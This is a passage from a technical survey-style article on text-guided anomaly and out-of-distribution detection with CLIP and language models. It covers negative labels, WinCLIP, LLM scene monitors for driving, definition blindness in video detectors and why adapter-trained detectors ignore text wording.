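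S(x) = P / (P + N),

where P is the sum of exp(s/T) over the names of known classes and N is the same sum over the negative labels. Suppose the gatekeeper uses "dog" against "cat", the groundskeeper uses "grass" against "snow", and T is 0.01, the value that Jiang and colleagues chose.

| Photograph | Similarity to "dog" / "cat" | Similarity to "grass" / "snow" | Gatekeeper's score | Groundskeeper's score |
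|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown cat on grass | 0.22 / 0.28 | 0.26 / 0.18 | 0.002 | 0.9997 |
| Brown dog on snow | 0.28 / 0.22 | 0.18 / 0.26 | 0.998 | 0.0003 |

The same network gives each employee the right alarm without the folder of photographs, because the written descriptions provide the context that the images could not.

Users rarely know which anomalies to name, so Jiang and colleagues take their negative labels from WordNet, a large database of English words. They use CLIP's text features to measure how far each noun and adjective is from the names of the known classes, and keep the 10,000 most distant. With ImageNet as the normal data, the method had an average AUROC of 94.2% and missed 25% of OOD images. In the same comparison, MCM missed 44%, and CLIPN, the model that did well on cars and food but poorly on faces, missed 31%.

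The improvement over MCM was largest on iNaturalist, where the share of missed images fell from 32% to 2%, presumably because its photographs are of plants and WordNet lists many plants. On textures, the share fell only from 59% to 44%, and CLIPN did slightly better.

Jiang and colleagues explain why a long list helps by treating each match between an image and a negative label as a random event. Suppose a normal image has a 1% chance of matching each word and an OOD image has a 2% chance. With 100 words, the expected numbers of matches are 1 and 2, which are too close to separate. With 10,000 words, they are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of about 10 and 14, so the two groups hardly overlap. The calculation assumes that the words are independent, but many have similar meanings. Performance peaked at 10,000 words and fell when the list grew to 50,000, because the later words were closer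 to the known classes.

Choosing distant words can also leave out useful ones. If the known classes are dog breeds, the list may omit "wolf" and "fox" because they are too close in meaning, yet these are the animals a detector is most likely to confuse with dogs. Anyone who needs the detector to flag foxes should add "fox" by hand.

Recent methods extend the list automatically. *NegAS* (2026) prompts a language model with the names of the known classes to generate candidate negative labels, then uses them to detect unfamiliar objects within a scene. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *TINS* that no list fixed in advance can cover everything a system will meet, so their method learns new negative labels from images that score low during use. Each label is a vector in CLIP's text feature space rather than a word, and training pulls it towards the low-scoring image and away from the average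 image of each known class. On the usual four OOD sets for ImageNet, TINS missed 6.7% of OOD images, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier method.

The second part of that training matters because some suspicious images are unusual members of known classes, and learning from them would teach the detector to reject more images like them. Like SAL, TINS learns from the anomalies in the test, so its result partly reflects this advantage. The employees' original disagreement can also come up again here, because if the gatekeeper's detector wrongly gives low scores to dogs on snow, the method may learn "snow" as a negative label.

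### Normal and damaged

In a factory, every photograph shows the same product and only its condition varies. *WinCLIP* (Jeong, Zou et al., 2023) therefore compares each image with descriptions of the product in normal and abnormal condition, such as "flawless bottle" and "damaged bottle". The OOD score is the softmax probability of the abnormal description.

Jeong and colleagues call anomaly detection ill-posed because it is open-ended, and they use language to narrow it. Their example is a hole in cloth, which is a defect in ordinary clothing but may be deliberate in distressed fashion. Photographs of normal products also can't show how large a scratch on a circuit board can be before it counts as a defect. A written description can at least distinguish a "scratch" from a "tiny yet acceptable scratch".

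They tested the contribution of each part of the description on MVTec AD, without using any of its training images:

| Description | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| "Normal" only | 34.2 |
| "Normal" against "anomalous" | 74.0 |
| Several words for each condition | 89.8 |
| Several sentence templates as well | 90.8 |
| Several crops of each image as well | 91.8 |

Scoring images only by their similarity to "normal" was worse than guessing, so naming the abnormal condition was essential. More specific words helped on some products. On VisA, the other collection of defects, adding phrases such as "missing part" raised the average AUROC only from 78.1% to 78.9%, but raised it from 51.2% to 56.5% for one type of circuit board.

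Some defects are easier to show than to describe. MVTec AD includes upside-down metal nuts, which a detector can recognise only if it has a reference for the correct orientation. Adding one photograph of a normal product to the descriptions raised the average AUROC to 93.1%, and four raised it to 95.2%. PatchCore, which uses all the normal photographs and no text, reached 99.6%. For a product with plenty of normal examples, a description is a poor substitute for the photographs, but it can still specify which deviations are acceptable.

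### Traffic lights on a truck

A short label can't easily describe an anomaly that arises from an unusual combination of familiar things. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples involving Tesla cars. One car's driving software disengaged while the car was following a truck carrying traffic lights that were switched off. Other cars braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. The cars had recognised the objects correctly but not the situation. Elhafsi and colleagues use "semantic anomaly" to mean this kind of case rather than a new object class. These cases resemble Ahmed and Courville's bed in the kitchen, except that here the odd surroundings matter to the task.

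Their monitor uses an object detector to convert each camera image into a text list of objects and their locations, such as "a traffic light on a truck". It gives this list to a language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, along with a description of the driving task and an instruction to reason step by step about whether anything in the scene could cause an error. The written description of the task supplies the context, so nobody has to list the anomalies.

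Elhafsi and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 anomalies in a driving simulator and compared it with the Mahalanobis distance and SCOD, a method that measures how uncertain the car's object detector is. They also checked whether each monitor flagged the object detector's mistakes on ordinary roads. The figures are percentages.

| Monitor | Semantic anomalies caught | False alarms | Object detector's mistakes caught | False alarms |
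|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92 | 22 | 9 | 42 |
| SCOD | 30 | 7 | 80 | 46 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48 | 21 | 39 | 55 |

The language model caught almost twice as many semantic anomalies as the Mahalanobis distance at a similar false-alarm rate. But it was nearly useless for detecting misidentified objects, because a mistaken description can still be plausible, so a car would need both kinds of monitor.

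The scoring behind the 92% was somewhat generous. A monitor checked the scene twice a second and got credit if it raised an alarm at any moment while the anomaly was in view. False alarms were also frequent, at 46% of observations in ordinary scenes with traffic lights. Most of the errors came from the object detector, which sometimes reported billboards that did not exist. When Elhafsi and colleagues supplied correct descriptions instead, the language model caught all 50 anomalies and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%.

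In a second experiment, a robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls while an extra object lay on the table. The language model flagged 86% of the objects that resembled a block or bowl and 16% of those that did not. An autoencoder flagged 51% and 24%, respectively. However, words were sometimes too coarse. The model did not flag a light brown hat as a possible distraction from an orange bowl because the two colours have different names, although they look alike.

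These error rates are now mainly of historical interest. Text-davinci-003 could not process images, while later models can examine a picture directly, which removes the step that caused most of the errors. That does not guarantee that they notice what is wrong. Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues (2025), in *CAVE*, collected 361 everyday photographs and screenshots from Reddit, 309 of them with something odd in them, and asked eight models to describe any anomalies. The best result came from GPT-4o, with an F1 score of 57%. (F1 combines the share of anomalies that a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct.)

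The models scored much higher, 81% to 91%, at explaining an anomaly once somebody had pointed it out. They apparently had most of the relevant common sense but often missed the problem or flagged something harmless. The prompt did not define an anomaly for a particular task, so the models also had to infer what people would find odd. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these scores don't establish the limit of what models could do in 2026.

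### Inspect only the grey wire

A high score with a written description doesn't prove that the description affected the result. A detector with good image features might find the same defects whatever the text says. Changing the text while keeping the same images would show whether the description matters.

In *A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection*, Samele, Lomurno and colleagues (2026) varied the text given to three specialised systems. AnomalyGPT is built around a language model, LogSAD combines ready-made networks without further training, and AA-CLIP adapts CLIP's features to defects. On MVTec AD, AnomalyGPT had an AUROC of 97.4% with its original prompt. Rewording the prompt, removing the list of possible defects or removing the statement about what is normal left the score unchanged. It fell to 82.6% only when the name of the object was also removed. LogSAD gave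 identical results with the product's name, a detailed description and the word "object", while AA-CLIP's AUROC varied by less than half a point.

Perhaps the systems didn't need the extra text, since every visible defect in that test counted as abnormal. The next test made the instruction essential. For nine kinds of product, Samele and colleagues recorded which part each defect affects, and then told the systems to inspect a single part, such as the grey wire in a cable. At first only intact products counted as normal, and then products with defects in other parts did too. The table shows the AUROC in per cent.

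| System | Only intact products are normal | Defects elsewhere are also normal |
|---|---|---|
| AnomalyGPT | 90.3 | 66.3 |
| AA-CLIP | 79.1 | 64.7 |
| LogSAD | 97.6 | 73.0 |
| LogSAD with a mask | 73.6 | 65.1 |

All three systems kept responding to defects they were instructed to disregard. A score of 66.3% does not show that AnomalyGPT followed the instruction even part of the time, because a detector that ignored it could score about the same. If defects in all parts were equally easy to see, such a detector would score 90.3% on comparisons with intact products and 50% on comparisons with products that had defects elsewhere. If intact products made up 40% of the normal images, its overall AUROC would be 0.4 × 90.3 + 0.6 × 50 = 66.1%.

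Samele and colleagues added the mask in the last row to LogSAD as a remedy. It compares each image patch's CLIP features with the names of the chosen part and the other parts, and sets the patch's anomaly score to zero if another part fits better. This reduced the drop between the two tests from 24.6 to 8.5 points, which they interpret as a recovery of instruction-following. But the mask also hid many real defects, for example when a crack changed the colour of the part, and LogSAD still scored better without it in both tests. The mask improved the result on the harder test only when the instruction covered three parts (95.0% against 91.8%).

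Samele and colleagues also photographed assembled electrical panels, where the defects include missing screws and swapped cables. Naming the defect and the component did not improve any system's decisions. AnomalyGPT's AUROC was 78.6% with a general prompt and 71.2% with specific ones, although the specific prompts helped it mark the right area. The individual figures are uncertain because there were only 53 defective panels across 14 defect types.

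### Shootings and explosions

Some video systems let the user define the anomaly in words, so the same recording can produce an alarm for shootings or for explosions. Researchers test these systems by changing the definition and measuring the AUROC each time. *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection* (Song and Lee, 2026) shows that a detector can score well on this test without using the definition.

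The problem lies in what counts as normal. If the definition is "shooting", then explosions count as normal, but so does every frame in which nothing happens, and there are far more of those. AUROC is an average over pairs of frames, so it splits exactly into two parts:

AUROC = ω × AUROC against uneventful frames + (1 − ω) × AUROC against other anomalies,

where ω is the share of uneventful frames among those that count as normal. On UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance videos, ω is 96.4% in a test called Drift@5. A system called LaGoVAD scored 80.8% against uneventful frames and 49.9% against other anomalies, so its overall result was

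0.964 × 80.8 + 0.036 × 49.9 = 79.7%.

LaGoVAD did no better than chance at telling the anomaly the user wanted from other anomalies, but doing this perfectly would have raised its overall score by only 1.8 points, to 81.5%.

Song and Lee checked this on two other video collections by testing a branch of LaGoVAD that never receives the definition. It gives each frame the same score whatever the user asks for. On XD-Violence the branch had an AUROC of 84.7%, compared with 85.9% for the full system, and on MSAD it had 84.7% compared with 85.2%. They call this failure definition blindness. (Unlike in label blindness, the system may have the relevant information but does not use the user's request to select it.)

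Their tests remove the easy comparisons. One leaves out the uneventful frames and measures whether the system ranks the requested anomaly above the others. Another keeps the frames fixed and measures how much the AUROC rises when the definition matches the event. A system that ignores the definition gains exactly zero on the second test, however good it is at finding anomalies. The same check could be used in the dog park. If the gatekeeper's and groundskeeper's descriptions produce the same ranking of the cat and the dog on snow, the detector isn't following the text.

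Song and Lee also propose a remedy, Definition-Contrastive Scoring (DeCoS), which scores each definition relative to its competitors. It takes the similarity between a frame and a definition, subtracts the frame's similarity to a description of normal events, and then subtracts the average of these differences over all the definitions. Suppose the differences for one frame are 0.10 for "shooting", 0.14 for "explosion" and 0.06 for "fighting". Their average is 0.10, so the results are 0, 0.04 and −0.04. Subtracting the average removes whatever made the frame look alarming in general and leaves only the evidence for a particular event. DeCoS then adds a learned correction, which also averages zero, and multiplies the result by the score of an ordinary anomaly detector so that uneventful frames stay near zero.

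On XD-Violence, this raised the AUROC against other anomalies from 41.0% for LaGoVAD to 87.1%. It was still 86.3% when Song and Lee replaced the event names with descriptions that did not contain those names. On UCF-Crime, DeCoS was much better than LaGoVAD at distinguishing one anomaly from another, but it scored slightly lower on the older measure, Drift@5 (78.5% against 79.7%). Choosing a system by Drift@5 would therefore have favored LaGoVAD, even though it ignores the request.

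DeCoS needs a list of competing definitions, and that list is part of the context. Scoring a definition of "explosion" against "shooting" cancels different evidence than scoring it against "fireworks". Song and Lee drew their definitions from the events in existing video collections, so the results don't show how well DeCoS would handle an unusual request.

### When training makes the words irrelevant

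Better design might correct definition blindness, but in one common type of detector the meaning of the text cannot matter. *Do Words Matter?* (Basaran, Ceylan and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that keep two text vectors fixed, one for "normal" and one for "abnormal", and train a small network called an adapter to adjust the image features to them.

Let a_N and a_A be the two text vectors and u the adjusted features of an image patch, all of length 1. The probability that the patch is abnormal depends only on

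k × u · (a_A − a_N),

where k is a fixed scale. The text therefore affects the result only through the difference between the two vectors. Suppose this difference points east, and the adapter has learned to give abnormal patches features that also point east. If somebody replaces the descriptions with random vectors whose difference points north, and trains the adapter again, it can turn all its outputs by 90 degrees. Every dot product, and so every probability, is then the same as before.

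Basaran and colleagues prove that two pairs of text vectors allow exactly the same anomaly maps if k‖a_A − a_N‖ is the same for both and the adapter can learn any rotation. The length of the difference a_A − a_N matters because the adjusted features always have length 1, so the adapter can't compensate by making them longer. The direction of the difference, which carries the meaning, doesn't affect what the detector can learn. Neither does swapping the descriptions of "normal" and "abnormal" before training, since that reverses the difference without changing its length.

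A theorem about what a detector can learn doesn't guarantee what it will learn in a limited training run, so Basaran and colleagues also trained detectors on seven medical datasets. Replacing correct medical descriptions with random vectors that had the right difference in length changed AUROC by only about 0.2 points on average. Using another dataset's descriptions, such as those of liver scans for brain scans, changed it by at most 1.7 points.

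Changing the length of the difference vector had a much larger effect. The difference between two descriptions with a cosine similarity of 0.986 has length 0.17, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular vectors. In a medical detector called MVFA, replacing the descriptions with perpendicular vectors lowered the average AUROC from 94.8% to 73.7%, and correcting the scale brought it back to 94.5%, still without any text. Without that correction, the drop could be mistaken for evidence that the medical wording was essential.

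These detectors get their context from their training examples, which include real or artificial anomalies. As in outlier exposure, the network learns what to flag from these examples, and the written descriptions add nothing. Curating expert descriptions for such a system is probably wasted effort.

The theorem does not apply to MCM, NegLabel or WinCLIP, because they have no adapter to train and changing the words directly changes the score. It also stops applying once the adapter is frozen. Replacing one random pair of vectors with another then lowered the average AUROC by 9.5 to 19.6 points. But a frozen detector that kept its original random pair worked about as well on a new medical dataset as one with proper descriptions, so the vectors have to match the adapter but don't have to represent meaningful text.

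When a single adapter handles several kinds of product, the angles between the pairs of descriptions also matter, because one rotation cannot adjust to each pair independently. On VisA, Basaran and colleagues rotated each product's pair separately, which spread the pairs apart without adding any meaning, and AUROC rose from 86.2% to 91.8%. In CLIP, the two descriptions in each pair differ in nearly the same direction for every product, which seems to have reduced performance.

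### Do general-purpose models follow the definition?

Most of this evidence that text has no effect concerns specialised detectors. Samele and colleagues left out general vision-language models, which answer questions about images, because they do not produce the anomaly maps the benchmark needs. Song and Lee included four, all open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The first three numeric columns show the AUROC (%) for ranking the requested anomaly above other anomalies. The last column shows how many points of AUROC the matching definition adds in real videos that contain several kinds of anomaly.

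| System | UCF-Crime | XD-Violence | MSAD | Gain in real videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaGoVAD | 45.2 | 41.0 | 49.0 | 1.2 |
| VadCLIP | 52.0 | 60.8 | 59.4 | 19.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.4 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 62.5 | 68.4 | 68.5 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 61.3 | 66.5 | 67.4 | −6.1 |
| InternVL3 | 64.9 | 71.1 | 71.0 | −2.6 |
| DeCoS | 76.1 | 87.1 | 78.3 | 36.1 |

In the first three columns, every general model except LLaVA-1.5 beat both LaGoVAD and VadCLIP, which were built to detect anomalies in video. The general models clearly responded to the definition. They also did well on artificial videos that Song and Lee made by joining two clips with different events, where the matching definition raised scores by as much as 36 points.

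The advantage disappeared in real videos, where the matching definition made almost no difference or slightly lowered the score, possibly because events in a real video share the same place and people, and a shooting and a fight may look similar. But this test had only 43 videos, all from XD-Violence, and even DeCoS's gain varied by about nine points between runs.

Results from small open models are also weak evidence about the leading models of 2026, which are much more capable. Larger and more capable models may well follow a written definition better, although Qwen3-VL did slightly worse here than the older Qwen2.5-VL. A factory or dog park that wants to use a newer model can check whether it follows the definition by testing it on a few dozen images that two definitions should rank in opposite orders.
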